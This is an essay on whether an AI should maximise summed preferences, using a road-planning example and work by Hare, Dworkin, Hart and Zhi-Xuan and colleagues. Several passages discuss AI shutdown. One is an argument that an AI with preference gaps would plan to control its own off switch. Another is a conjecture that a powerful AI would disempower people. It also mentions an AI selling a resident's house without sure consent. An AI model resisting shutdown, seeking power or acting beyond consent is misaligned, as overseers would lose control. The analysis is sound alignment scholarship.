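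Baum runs into this problem when he doubts that reflection always improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful argument that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks reflection made Benatar's views worse. Most people would agree, but they would be judging by the common-sense views that Benatar's argument challenges. Baum notes a similar circularity in the claim that crowds make better moral choices than individuals, which needs a standard of "better" other than whatever the crowd chooses.

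Some tests of an AI's predictions don't require a moral standard. The AI could predict how a group of residents would feel about traffic after living beside a busy road for a month, and researchers could arrange for them to do so. It could also predict what students will think of a moral argument after studying it for a year. A method that failed such tests should not be trusted with harder predictions. But these predictions are short-distance, or medium-distance at most. Researchers can't test a long-distance prediction in the same way, because nobody can spend a thousand years growing wiser to check it, and the person could not recognise the answer as her own.

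In the questions at the end of his essay, Yudkowsky considers the claim that some rights hold whatever anyone thinks of them. He replied that the AI could learn of such a right only from the people who believe in it, because it is not recorded anywhere else. If most people's extrapolated wishes did not include the right, the majority might win. He still refused to write a list of rights into the first method, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten wrong. But he also said he would decline to help people do some things even if their extrapolated wishes agreed on them. His objection would then have to rest on something other than the wishes of the people consulted.

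## Counting a moral opponent's conviction as a preference

An AI that maximises preference satisfaction can count any objection as a preference, including the objection that it should not maximise preference satisfaction. Suppose the valley route is 700 units ahead, as it was when the quarry families had stopped wanting quiet. Fifty people write to say that the government promised never to build in the valley and must keep its word, whatever the totals are. The AI calculates that breaking the promise would reduce each objector's preference satisfaction by 6 units. It subtracts 300 from the valley route's lead, which leaves the route 400 ahead, and builds the road there. If the reduction were 15 units each, it would subtract 750 and build over the hill instead.

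The AI can check whether the government made the promise described in the letters. If it didn't, the writers would stop minding once they knew, so an AI that counts informed preferences would subtract nothing. But the writers also claimed that a promise binds the government even when breaking it would satisfy people more. The AI never checks whether that is true, and it would subtract the same 300 units whether the claim was obviously true or obviously false.

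If a resident writes that the AI has added up the commuters' scores wrongly, the AI checks its arithmetic. It would be absurd to leave the total alone and deduct a few units for her annoyance. But when someone says the AI should not be adding scores at all, it only deducts the few units, although she also thinks it has made a mistake. If the fifty letter-writers persuaded another seventy people, the deduction would rise to 720 and the road would go over the hill, even though their argument would be no better than before.

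Tomasik defends weighing moral convictions as preferences. He imagines a universe with no life, where nothing matters, and then adds Chris, who believes he has a duty to build domino towers. Since no other ethical view exists, Chris in a sense ought to build them. Tomasik then adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers. If she holds her view twice as strongly as Chris holds his, it exists twice as much, so to speak, and should get twice the weight. Extending this to any number of beings with convictions of finite strength gives preference utilitarianism.

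The argument is appealing if the only issue is which of the two gets their way, but Chris thinks the towers ought to go up whether or not he believes they should. Weighing each conviction by its strength is a third moral view that neither he nor Dorothy holds, and it needs its own defence. Tomasik describes this problem in his arguments with conservationists, who say that the value of wild nature outweighs the pain of the animals living in it. When he counts the preferences of all the animals that other animals eat alive, the conservationists' convictions become negligible. They may reply that his method is biased in his favour, and they have a point, because choosing to count preferences already settles the dispute his way.

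### Hare's fanatic

In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) examined what a liberal can say to a fascist who overrides other people's interests in pursuit of an ideal. He thought he could argue with most persecutors on grounds they would have to accept. In the best-known case, a Nazi discovers that his own parents were Jewish. If he now says that his family should live, he never accepted that all Jews should die, and he has to withdraw that judgement. But he might say that the Nazis should kill him and his family too, and Hare called someone who would say this a fanatic.

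The fanatic can't be faulted for inconsistency. *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) traces this difficulty to Hare's sharp distinction between interests and ideals. When interests conflict, the logic of "ought" commits people to principles that bind everyone in similar circumstances, but where ideals are concerned, a person ought to do whatever accords with his ideal. The logic therefore doesn't prevent anyone from becoming a fanatic.

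Oliveira's *Fanático moral* discusses separately the answers Hare gave to the fanatic in *Freedom and Reason* and *Moral Thinking*. In the earlier book, Hare relied largely on fanatics being rare, since few people would persist after vividly imagining being the victim. In the later one, he treated an ideal as a preference like any other, with a certain strength. Suppose the fanatic wants his victim dead with strength 50, and the victim wants to live with strength 90. By Conditional Reflection, the fanatic must acquire a preference of 90 for surviving if he were in the victim's place, which outweighs his own preference of 50. If he still disagrees, Hare's view is that he has not faced the facts or is not thinking clearly. Hare admitted that someone's ideal could in principle be stronger than all the opposing preferences together. His theory would then imply that the fanatic's ideal should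 prevail, but he thought no real person had an ideal that strong.

He may well have been right about individuals, since a lone persecutor would have to care about his ideal more than all his victims care about their lives. But a sum over everyone's preferences can favour persecution without a fanatic. If 1,000 people would each lose 90 units by being driven out of a country, they would lose 90,000 in all. Prejudice could plausibly be mild and common enough that ten million others would each gain a hundredth of a unit from the expulsion, or 100,000 in all.

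Hare's further defence was the idea of two levels of moral thinking, which the profile *Richard Hare* counts among his major contributions. In everyday life, he argued, people should stick to firm principles, such as a ban on persecution, because they calculate badly and tend to favour themselves. This is good advice for people and for an AI with poor estimates. But it wouldn't restrain the archangel, who never miscalculates, and it would restrain an AI less as its estimates improved.

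The strength of a conviction is also a poor guide to whether it is right. In 1816 William Wilberforce, a leader of the British campaign against the slave trade, cheerfully accepted being called a fanatic. An AI maximising preference satisfaction then might have reached his conclusion, because enslaved people wanted so badly to be free. But it would have counted his speeches only as evidence of how strongly he objected, just as it would have counted a slave trader's speeches as evidence of how strongly the trader objected to abolition.

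### Dworkin's Nazi

Ronald Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), argued that a utilitarian contradicts himself by weighing such convictions at all. He thinks utilitarianism is attractive because it treats people as equals, giving extra weight to a preference only if it is more intense. A constitution that counted one woman's preferences double would lose this appeal. But suppose the constitution is neutral, and many people love this woman, Sarah, so much that they want her preferences to count double. If the government counts that wish, she ends up with far more than she otherwise would, much as if the constitution had favoured her openly.

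A utilitarian will reply that the government is only taking account of the disappointment Sarah's admirers will feel, not agreeing with them. Dworkin thinks this reply is too quick. He imagines a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. Under utilitarianism, nobody's preferences count for more because of who they are. If utilitarianism is true, the Nazi's theory is false and officials should try to defeat it, so they cannot also have a duty to satisfy the Nazi's wish as energetically as any other. Utilitarianism contradicts the Nazi's theory but not a love of poetry or a preference for push-pin, a children's game, so officials can be neutral between those two.

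Dworkin's argument does not quite show a contradiction. It can be true both that everyone counts equally and that a Nazi wants, with strength 5, for them not to. If the preferences on his side are stronger in total, Jews get less because other people's preferences outweighed theirs. The Nazi thinks they should get less even if nobody wants it, so the AI has not accepted his theory. But the argument still succeeds as a complaint about equality. The victims lose because other people despise them, and it is little comfort that the AI does not. This complaint relies on the idea that equality requires more than equal weight in a sum.

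Dworkin describes one consistent way to count the Nazi's wish, which is to use utilitarianism only as a thin theory of how a community should choose its constitution. The Nazi and the utilitarian would then be equally entitled to the constitution they prefer, and the theory would not determine which constitution was just. He sets this version aside because utilitarians normally claim to know what justice requires. An AI's designers could adopt it, but the AI would then have to help set up a Nazi constitution if enough people wanted one badly enough.

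### One flat and five neighbours

The choice of which preferences to count can change what the AI decides. Suppose a city asks an AI to allocate a flat that is worth 10 units to Ann and 8 to Bea. If the AI counts only their preferences, Ann gets the flat. But suppose five neighbours each have a preference of 1 unit against Ann having it. If the AI counts those too, giving the flat to Ann scores 10 − 5 = 5 and giving it to Bea still scores 8, so Bea gets it.

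Whether this is unfair to Ann depends on why the neighbours mind. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises a distinction Dworkin drew in 1977 between "personal" preferences, about what I do or get, and "external" ones, about what other people do or get. He wanted governments to ignore external preferences when they distribute goods and opportunities. Harsanyi's exclusion is narrower and covers only antisocial preferences, such as envy and malice. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he says that the part of a person that has these preferences has no claim to be heard, although the person remains a member of the moral community.

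| Why the neighbours mind | Who gets the flat if the AI excludes what Dworkin would | Who gets it if the AI excludes what Harsanyi would |
|---|---|---|
| Ann practises the trumpet at night | Bea | Bea |
| They envy Ann's family | Ann | Ann |
| They sincerely believe that unmarried women should not live alone | Ann | Bea |
| They think Bea has the better claim because she has waited longer | Ann | Bea |

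The belief about unmarried women need not involve any ill will, so Harsanyi's rule doesn't exclude it, and Ann loses her home because of how other people think she should live. Harsanyi knew he had no general test for which preferences to exclude. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed that morality requires respect only for legitimate interests, but Harsanyi conceded that Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for them, and he left the problem for another occasion. He also noted that J. J. C. Smart disagreed with excluding antisocial preferences. Smart's position is easier to hold for anyone who wants preferences to be the only standard, since nobody has to judge a wish before counting it. But it protects Ann from envious neighbours only if there are few of them.

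Dworkin's exclusion protects Ann better but creates a problem in the last row. If Bea has waited longer, perhaps she should have the flat. Dworkin would want officials to consider whether waiting gives her a claim, and to give her the flat if it does, whether or not any neighbour cares. An AI that only adds up preferences cannot do this. If its designers take the neighbours' moral views out of the sum and change nothing else, the AI will neither count those views nor consider whether they are right.

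In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political philosopher Robert Goodin looked for reasons a utilitarian could accept for filtering preferences. He distinguished filters, which limit what is counted in the sum, from rights, which limit what a society may do with the result. Some filters come from people's own preferences about their preferences, as when a smoker wishes she did not want cigarettes. People also filter their own demands when they have to defend them in public. A neighbour who would admit on a private form that she envies Ann might be ashamed to say so at a meeting.

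This is the least intrusive of the proposals, because the neighbours launder their own preferences. It fails when people are not ashamed of the preferences it is meant to remove. In a town where everyone thinks that unmarried women should not live alone, a neighbour who said so at the meeting would get applause. Public discussion also tends to remove different preferences from the ones Dworkin would exclude. It encourages people to put forward their views about fairness and the common good, which he would keep out of the sum, and to play down selfish wants, which he would count. An AI cannot choose between this proposal and Dworkin's by consulting people's preferences, since it first has to decide which preferences to consult.

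Each exclusion relies on a standard beyond preferences themselves. For Harsanyi it is goodwill, and for Dworkin it is equality, although he presents equality as the reason for being a utilitarian. Joel Feinberg defended excluding moralistic preferences by arguing that laws based on them take away people's autonomy. Goodin's filters come closest to relying on preferences alone, but somebody still has to decide that a wish people can defend in public deserves more weight than one they keep to themselves. Sen and Williams point out that valuing personal preferences more highly than "external" ones already means giving up utilitarianism, even if preferences keep a special role.

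Sorting the preferences is difficult too. The neighbours may dislike both the trumpet and the kind of woman they take Ann to be, and be unable to say how much each matters. Dworkin doubts that more information would help, because the words people use for motives are too coarse to separate them. He suggests that in such cases the law may restrict someone only if the restriction does her no serious damage, even in her own eyes. The neighbours' mixed feelings might then justify asking Ann to practise in a rehearsal room, but not leaving her homeless. The rule is humane, but someone has to decide which damage is serious, and reasonable officials will disagree.

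### Hart's objections

Dworkin originally described the problem as a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised this description in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; reprinted in Nino, *Rights*, 1992). Hart argued that nobody's preferences count twice, and that discarding the wishes of Sarah's admirers would fail to treat those admirers as equals. In the flat example, each neighbour's 1 unit enters the sum once.

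Dworkin answered that Hart's objection would be good if people were voting, because a neighbour who used her only vote for Bea would have none left for herself. But in a sum of preferences, a neighbour who wants a quiet stairwell and also wants Bea in the flat has more influence than one who wants only the quiet stairwell. So does a neighbour who wants a quiet stairwell and a bigger balcony. The extra influence comes from having more wishes, which is no reason to single out wishes about other people. Hart seems to have the stronger argument.

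His claim that losing carries no insult is less successful. He thinks that when the majority's preferences outweigh a minority's, the only message is that the minority is too small. Dworkin replies that whether losing is an insult depends on which preferences decided the outcome. If Ann loses the flat because of the trumpet, she can accept that other people need to sleep. But if she loses it because her neighbours find her way of life disgusting, their contempt is the reason. The AI does the same arithmetic in both cases, so the total doesn't show the difference.

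Hart also pointed out that some convictions about other people are admirable. He thought the disinterested support of liberals tipped the balance when England repealed its laws against homosexual relationships in 1967, and he asked how counting that support could violate anyone's right to equal treatment. Dworkin replied that those liberals never argued that repeal was right because many people wanted it. He said their case would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had supported repeal, although the reform could not then have happened in practice. The people who wrote about the promise could say the same, since they were giving the government a reason that they would have thought good even if only one of them had written.

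Hart's last objection is that banning a religion is wrong because it takes away liberty. If the only problem were unequal treatment, a tyrant could fix it by banning every religion. Dworkin replies that this assumes rights protect timeless human interests, whereas he thinks people's rights depend partly on the theory of the common good they are meant to limit. His reply is hard to accept on behalf of a believer who is forbidden to worship, since she is no better off when her neighbours are forbidden too. If Hart is right about her, the reason to protect her comes neither from the sum of preferences nor from the equality that is supposed to justify adding them up.

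### What an outside critic is claiming

The force of an external critique also depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists think that some of them are true whatever anyone believes. For a realist, someone who says that maximising preference satisfaction is the wrong aim is saying that a theory is false, and she could be right even if every living person disagreed. (A preference utilitarian can be a realist too, and will say that she is mistaken.)

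If realism is true, an AI could treat a conviction as evidence. In an assistance game, an objection is evidence of what the person wants. Here it would be evidence of what is right, and the two can differ greatly. If a thousand people believe that promises bind governments because they all heard the same sermon, their wishes add a thousand weights to the sum, but their agreement is not much better evidence than the belief of one person who heard it. A single critic with a new argument adds one weight and may deserve far more attention. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the promise binds, and thinks that it would be three times as likely to meet so good an argument if the claim were true. The probability rises to

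(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The figure of three is hard to justify, because there is no record of which past moral arguments reached correct conclusions. An AI that reasoned like this would also have a different objective. It would be trying to do what is right, with preference satisfaction as its current theory of what that is.

Hare denied that there are moral facts for a critic to appeal to. If his derivation of the preference sum works, a critic who rejects the sum has reasoned badly, declines to make moral judgements at all, or has an ideal strong enough to survive the argument. In the last case, the sum gives her ideal its due weight. So if the derivation works, counting her conviction as a preference would be a complete answer to it. But the derivation has the gaps that Rabinowicz describes. If it fails, someone who says that the government ought to keep its promise regardless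 of the totals is using "ought" correctly, but prescribing something other than maximising the sum.

Subjectivists think that right and wrong depend on a person's own attitudes, perhaps after careful reflection. This doesn't by itself justify the objective, because even if moral views are only preferences, it doesn't follow that all preferences deserve equal weight, or that a person should replace her own values with the sum of everyone's. Someone who believes either is expressing a value of her own, such as impartiality. Tomasik, for example, rejects moral realism, says that his attraction to the preference view is more like "being nice", and suggests that he might give it a quarter of his effort and leave the rest to his own values.

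A subjectivist can therefore reject the objective without claiming any authority beyond her own values. Suppose she cares about the children at the valley school, but many people far away want those children to breathe exhaust fumes. They would still want this if they were fully informed, and they will never hear how the road turned out. If there are enough of them, total preference satisfaction is higher when the children breathe the fumes. She opposes this, and on her view of ethics no fact obliges her to accept that outcome.

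The AI will count her dislike of the plan in its sum, but her objection is about the fumes, not her own dislike. If it were about her dislike, the AI could satisfy her by making her stop caring about the children. She would think this left the children no better off, and that they had also lost someone who was on their side.

The critic cannot say that a preference utilitarian who sincerely holds the opposite values has made an error of fact or logic. She can point to consequences he has overlooked, appeal to other things he cares about, or try to stop him, but he can accuse her of imposing her will. Suppose she has money to help a resident of the valley street and wants to soundproof the resident's bedroom. The resident would rather she spent the money on protecting the hill, and would still prefer that after long reflection. If the critic pays for the soundproofing anyway, she is helping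 on her own terms rather than the resident's. This objection is serious, and it explains some of the objective's appeal to people who do not think any moral theory is true.

But adding up preferences also imposes on those who lose and on those who never agreed to settle the matter that way. A subjectivist can weigh this against everything else she cares about. She may defer to what people want in nearly all cases but refuse in a few, such as the fumes. An AI with a fixed objective of maximising preference satisfaction cannot make that exception, even if it understands her reasons, so she would have to persuade its designers to change the objective.

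## Replacing the objective with negotiated norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that the people with a stake in an AI system negotiate rules for it, and that the system follow those rules instead of maximising everyone's preference satisfaction. The rules would depend on the system's job. For example, a self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and a chatbot would avoid harmful language.

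They reach this proposal by rejecting four claims, which they group together as the "preferentist" approach to AI:

- People act roughly so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
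- An AI that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such views are by reading 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 per cent never explained what values are, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximising some kind of utility. These figures probably overstate how common the views are, because the sample consists of papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training AI on people's choices. Two readers of the same paper agreed only 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. A researcher can also train a chatbot to maximise a score without believing that preference satisfaction is all that matters.

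### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose two residents of the valley street want the road to go over the hill equally strongly. One needs her sleep, and the other thinks the government should keep its promise not to build in the valley. If the government offers free triple glazing, the first may change her mind, but the second won't. An AI given only their rankings of the two routes couldn't predict this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so an AI that learns only the preferences will often guess wrongly about options it hasn't asked about.

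A preference utilitarian can correctly answer that a complete ranking would include "the valley route with triple glazing", and that Hare's archangel would know where each resident placed it. But a real estimator sees only a few of anyone's rankings and needs the reasons to fill in the rest. So far the criticism is internal, since it concerns the AI misjudging what people want. It becomes external when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a theory of preference satisfaction doesn't address which preferences are acceptable. A ranking alone leaves out the reasons for it, which can be good or bad.

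Like Benavoli and colleagues, they doubt that everyone can rank everything. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, which is different from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, an extra $100 on one side would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. No utility function can represent her position, because it would assign each option a number, and either one number is higher or the two are equal. Harsanyi's proof of the weighted sum assumes that each person has a complete ranking, so it doesn't apply to her.

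### Trading in a circle

Defenders of expected utility reply that gaps in a person's preferences leave her open to exploitation. Suppose a woman owns a house with a garden. She can't rank it against a flat near her daughter, and she can't rank the flat against the same house without the garden. Someone offers to swap her house for the flat, and then the flat for the house without the garden. She has no objection to either swap, and she ends up with something plainly worse than what she started with.

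The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. So once she has given up the garden, she keeps the flat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent may have gaps in its preferences, and that designers might want to build them in. An AI with no preference between finishing its task and being switched off, for example, would seem to have no reason to resist shutdown.

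A critic of the paper answered that an AI able to plan ahead would have reason to close the gaps in its preferences. In the critic's example, an AI starts a task and learns whether conditions are lucky, which happens 90 per cent of the time, or unlucky. It prefers finishing a lucky task to finishing an unlucky one, but it can't rank either against shutting down, so it shuts down at random half the time. It therefore finishes a lucky task 45 per cent of the time and an unlucky one 5 per cent of the time. If it instead decides in advance to shut down whenever conditions are unlucky, and 44 per cent of the time when they are lucky, it still shuts down half the time but finishes only lucky tasks. This plan is better by the AI's own preferences, but it requires the AI to control its own off switch, which the gaps were supposed to make unnecessary.

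The defence was that an AI can plan ahead like this and still have gaps in its preferences, because it could just as well have picked a different plan at the start. The critic thought this freedom was useless, since designers who were happy with any of several complete rankings could choose one themselves. Thornley had already listed cases of this kind as a limitation of his proposal. The example seriously weakens the hope that gaps would make an AI safe to switch off, but it is much weaker evidence that the would-be emigrant is irrational. The critic found most of the paper's other arguments strong.

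### Judgements that no single ranking can satisfy

Even if everybody could rank everything, an AI might still be unable to combine the results acceptably. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes up proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. The simplest of them fits four imaginary worlds, with a number for how well each person's life goes:

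| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a vast number of others at 1 |
| C | As many people as in B, all at 2 |
| D | As many people as in B, all at 3 |

B seems no worse than A, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B if the crowd is large enough, because it removes an enormous inequality and nearly everyone gains. D is better than C, because everyone in it is better off. But A, where everybody flourishes, seems at least as good as D, where life is barely worth living. Together, these judgements imply that D is better than itself.

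An AI with a single objective has to reject at least one of these judgements. If it maximises total preference satisfaction, it ranks D above A. If it maximises the average, it ranks B below A. The hill route, which opened land for housing, involved a small version of this choice. Eckersley adds that learning the objective from people doesn't help, because they hold the same conflicting judgements.

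He concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a single, certain ranking of outcomes. It could leave some pairs unranked, though in the example it would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three settle the fourth. Or it could give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking gets at least one of the four wrong, so the four probabilities of error add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25 per cent or more. In general, in a circle of *k* such judgements, at least one has a probability of error of 1/*k* or higher.

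Eckersley suggests several things an uncertain AI could do, including nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but he admits that none is ideal. He also conjectures that a powerful AI that was certain of an open-ended objective would nearly always try to disempower everyone else, while an uncertain one would not unless others threatened a wide range of objectives. He supports this with a comparison to totalitarian politics but offers no proof. His hope for uncertain AI looks optimistic given the example of the AI that sold a resident's house when it was only 70 per cent sure that she wanted to sell.

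### Rules for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already align chatbots with something other than preferences, whatever they call it. The people who compare a chatbot's answers during training usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless they are. A rater may dislike an answer and still mark it as the more truthful one. Choices like hers are evidence about a standard such as truthfulness, and training the chatbot on them teaches it that standard, at least roughly.

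They suggest holding a general-purpose assistant to the standard of a good human assistant. An AI that meets this standard admits that it may not know what a person wants. When someone faces a choice like the emigrant's, it helps her understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets her values change without steering them, and it refuses to hurt other people on her behalf. If someone wants help with revenge, it tries to talk him out of it, even if he would prefer the revenge.

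These standards matter more when many people are involved. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers favours the chatbot, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving the copyright holders a veto, because respecting people includes taking their ownership seriously. They would also consider giving more say to the people most hurt by harmful language, partly because they tend to know more about the harm.

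Their other arguments against maximising combined preferences are practical. The calculation is too large for any central planner, no developer has an incentive to build a perfectly impartial AI, and a single system that ran everything would concentrate enormous power. These are good reasons not to attempt the maximisation, but a preference utilitarian can accept all of them and still regard the weighted sum as the right standard. In the road example, the calculation is small and the planner is a government, so the disagreement must be about something other than these practical problems.

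### The same road, weighed and negotiated

Take the version of the road example in which the families on the valley street have got used to a quarry and would lose only 3 units each. Suppose there is also a third option. The road runs through the valley, but lorries may not use it at night, and commuters pay a toll that compensates the residents. Measured against the hill route, the options look like this:

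| Route | Each of 100 residents | Each of 1,000 commuters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valley | −3 | +1 | 700 |
| Valley with a night ban and a toll | +1 | +0.5 | 600 |

An AI that maximises total preference satisfaction builds the plain valley route. It has already counted every resident's objection at full strength, so a resident who writes to object gives it no new information.

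Suppose residents and commuters negotiate a rule for any AI that plans roads, and agree that it may not put a main road beside people's homes unless those people end up no worse off. The residents would refuse a rule that sent traffic past whoever minded least, and the commuters would refuse one that banned all new roads near houses. Under the agreed rule, the AI builds the valley route with the night ban and the toll. The total is 100 units lower than it could have been, but nobody is worse off than they would be with the hill route.

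This arrangement doesn't need a common scale. If we double all the residents' numbers, they still refuse the plain valley route and accept the toll scheme, because each compares only her own prospects. But if the AI maximises the weighted sum, it would switch to the toll scheme, because the plain route now scores 1,000 − 600 = 400 and the toll scheme 500 + 200 = 700.

Negotiation also changes the position of the resident who cares about the government's promise. Her conviction counted for a few units in the sum, but now she can say that the government owes the street an answer, and the others have to give her one or offer terms on which she would release the government from its promise. Promises ordinarily work this way, since the person who received one can release the person who made it.

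But her power depends on who has to agree. If the residents decide by majority, her neighbours can outvote her, and her preference again counts as one among many. If every resident has a veto, any one of them can demand most of the commuters' remaining gain in return for agreeing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want rules that nobody could *reasonably* reject, a test they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. This test rules out objections from a resident who is only holding out for money. It may also rule out objections from one who cares about the promise, depending on who decides what is reasonable.

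### Agreement and its estimates

Agreement depends on preferences, because a resident can't decide whether to accept the toll without knowing what she wants. When preferences are summed, though, enough commuters can outweigh any loss to the residents, whereas adding commuters doesn't weaken a resident's refusal to agree.

However, bargaining doesn't correct preferences shaped by deprivation. Residents who stood to lose 12 units each would insist on more compensation than residents who stood to lose 3. If thirty years beside a quarry have taught the families to expect little, they will settle for less. Scanlon's test might protect them, since a person can have good reason to reject an offer that she would accept. But somebody then has to judge her reasons by a standard other than what she wants.

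The negotiators also need a starting point, which is what happens if talks fail. The residents did well because theirs was the hill route. If the government had announced that the plain valley route would go ahead unless everyone agreed on something else, the commuters could have refused to pay the toll. Whoever chooses the starting point therefore has much the same power as whoever chooses the baseline for an AI's influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require a fair starting position but leave open what makes one fair. Li (2026) also warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that consulting communities about AI can make inequality worse, because the results depend on how well each community can organise and make itself heard. For example, commuters with a lobbying group would do better than residents without one.

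A harder problem is that real negotiation is slow, and many affected parties can't take part, including the baby on the valley street, the deer and people not yet born. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI could follow the rules people *would* agree to. To do so, it must estimate what they want, how they would argue and where they would settle, which involves all the difficulties of estimating preferences and some new ones.

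Hypothetical agreement can also take away the power to refuse that made negotiation attractive. The AI may tell a resident who says "I don't agree" that she would have agreed after a fair discussion. If "what people would agree to" means whatever the AI's simulation predicts, she can't be right, just as she couldn't be when an approved procedure defined her preferences. Designers could let a real refusal override a simulated agreement, but the baby and the unborn can't refuse, so they would still depend on the simulation.

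*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) accepts that an AI can't simulate a fair negotiation every time it acts. It proposes using approximations that balance accuracy against the time and computing power available. For example, an AI might apply a familiar rule to an ordinary request, much as people use rules of thumb, and reserve an elaborate simulation for a new and serious one. But judging which approximation is more accurate requires knowing what the ideal agreement would have been, and nobody has ever observed one.

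Even so, negotiated rules require less estimation than the weighted sum does. The people concerned can read a rule about roads and homes before any AI applies it. The AI then needs to know only whether the residents end up worse off, not how many minutes saved by commuters would make up for an hour of residents' lost sleep. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such rules more easily than on a common scale for everyone's preferences. That is plausible, though they concede that failure to agree is most dangerous where an AI system does serious harm to outsiders. Where a system affects hardly anyone else, people can each use their own without a shared rule.

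### Values written down

Developers have started to write rules for their models in ordinary language. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a chatbot criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and is then trained on the revised versions. OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) classes both as "values-as-text", meaning that they state principles without any structure that defines them or relates them to one another.

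Principles such as "be helpful, harmless and honest" give an AI a reason to consider people outside the conversation without telling it to maximise anything, but they often leave unclear what it should do. Edelman and colleagues describe a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. The answers would help the student pass, though the student would learn more if the chatbot refused. The other students, who did their own work, also have an interest in what the chatbot does. A rule against harm might protect them, but only if the chatbot counts an unfair advantage as harm, which the rule doesn't specify. If developers add another rule after each mistake, they can't easily predict how it will interact with the existing ones. A rule such as "be safe" might lead a chatbot to refuse all medical questions.

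Edelman and colleagues criticise preferences for a similar lack of structure. To remedy both, they recommend "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it fits with the other things she cares about.

In one such method, an interviewer asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice. The test case is how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People who disagree about abortion may still agree that the reply should be kind and supportive, which a chatbot can act on. Asking them which advice it should give divides them into two camps, and asking for principles produces slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

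This is a promising way to find common ground, though Edelman and colleagues admit that the wider programme is still mostly theoretical. It works for the girl because a chatbot can be kind to her without deciding whether she should have an abortion. A road planner can listen kindly to everyone on the valley street but still has to decide where to put the road. The method also has to distinguish values from slogans. A resident who writes only "Save our valley" may be repeating a campaign poster, or may be expressing a value they hold after living there for sixty years.
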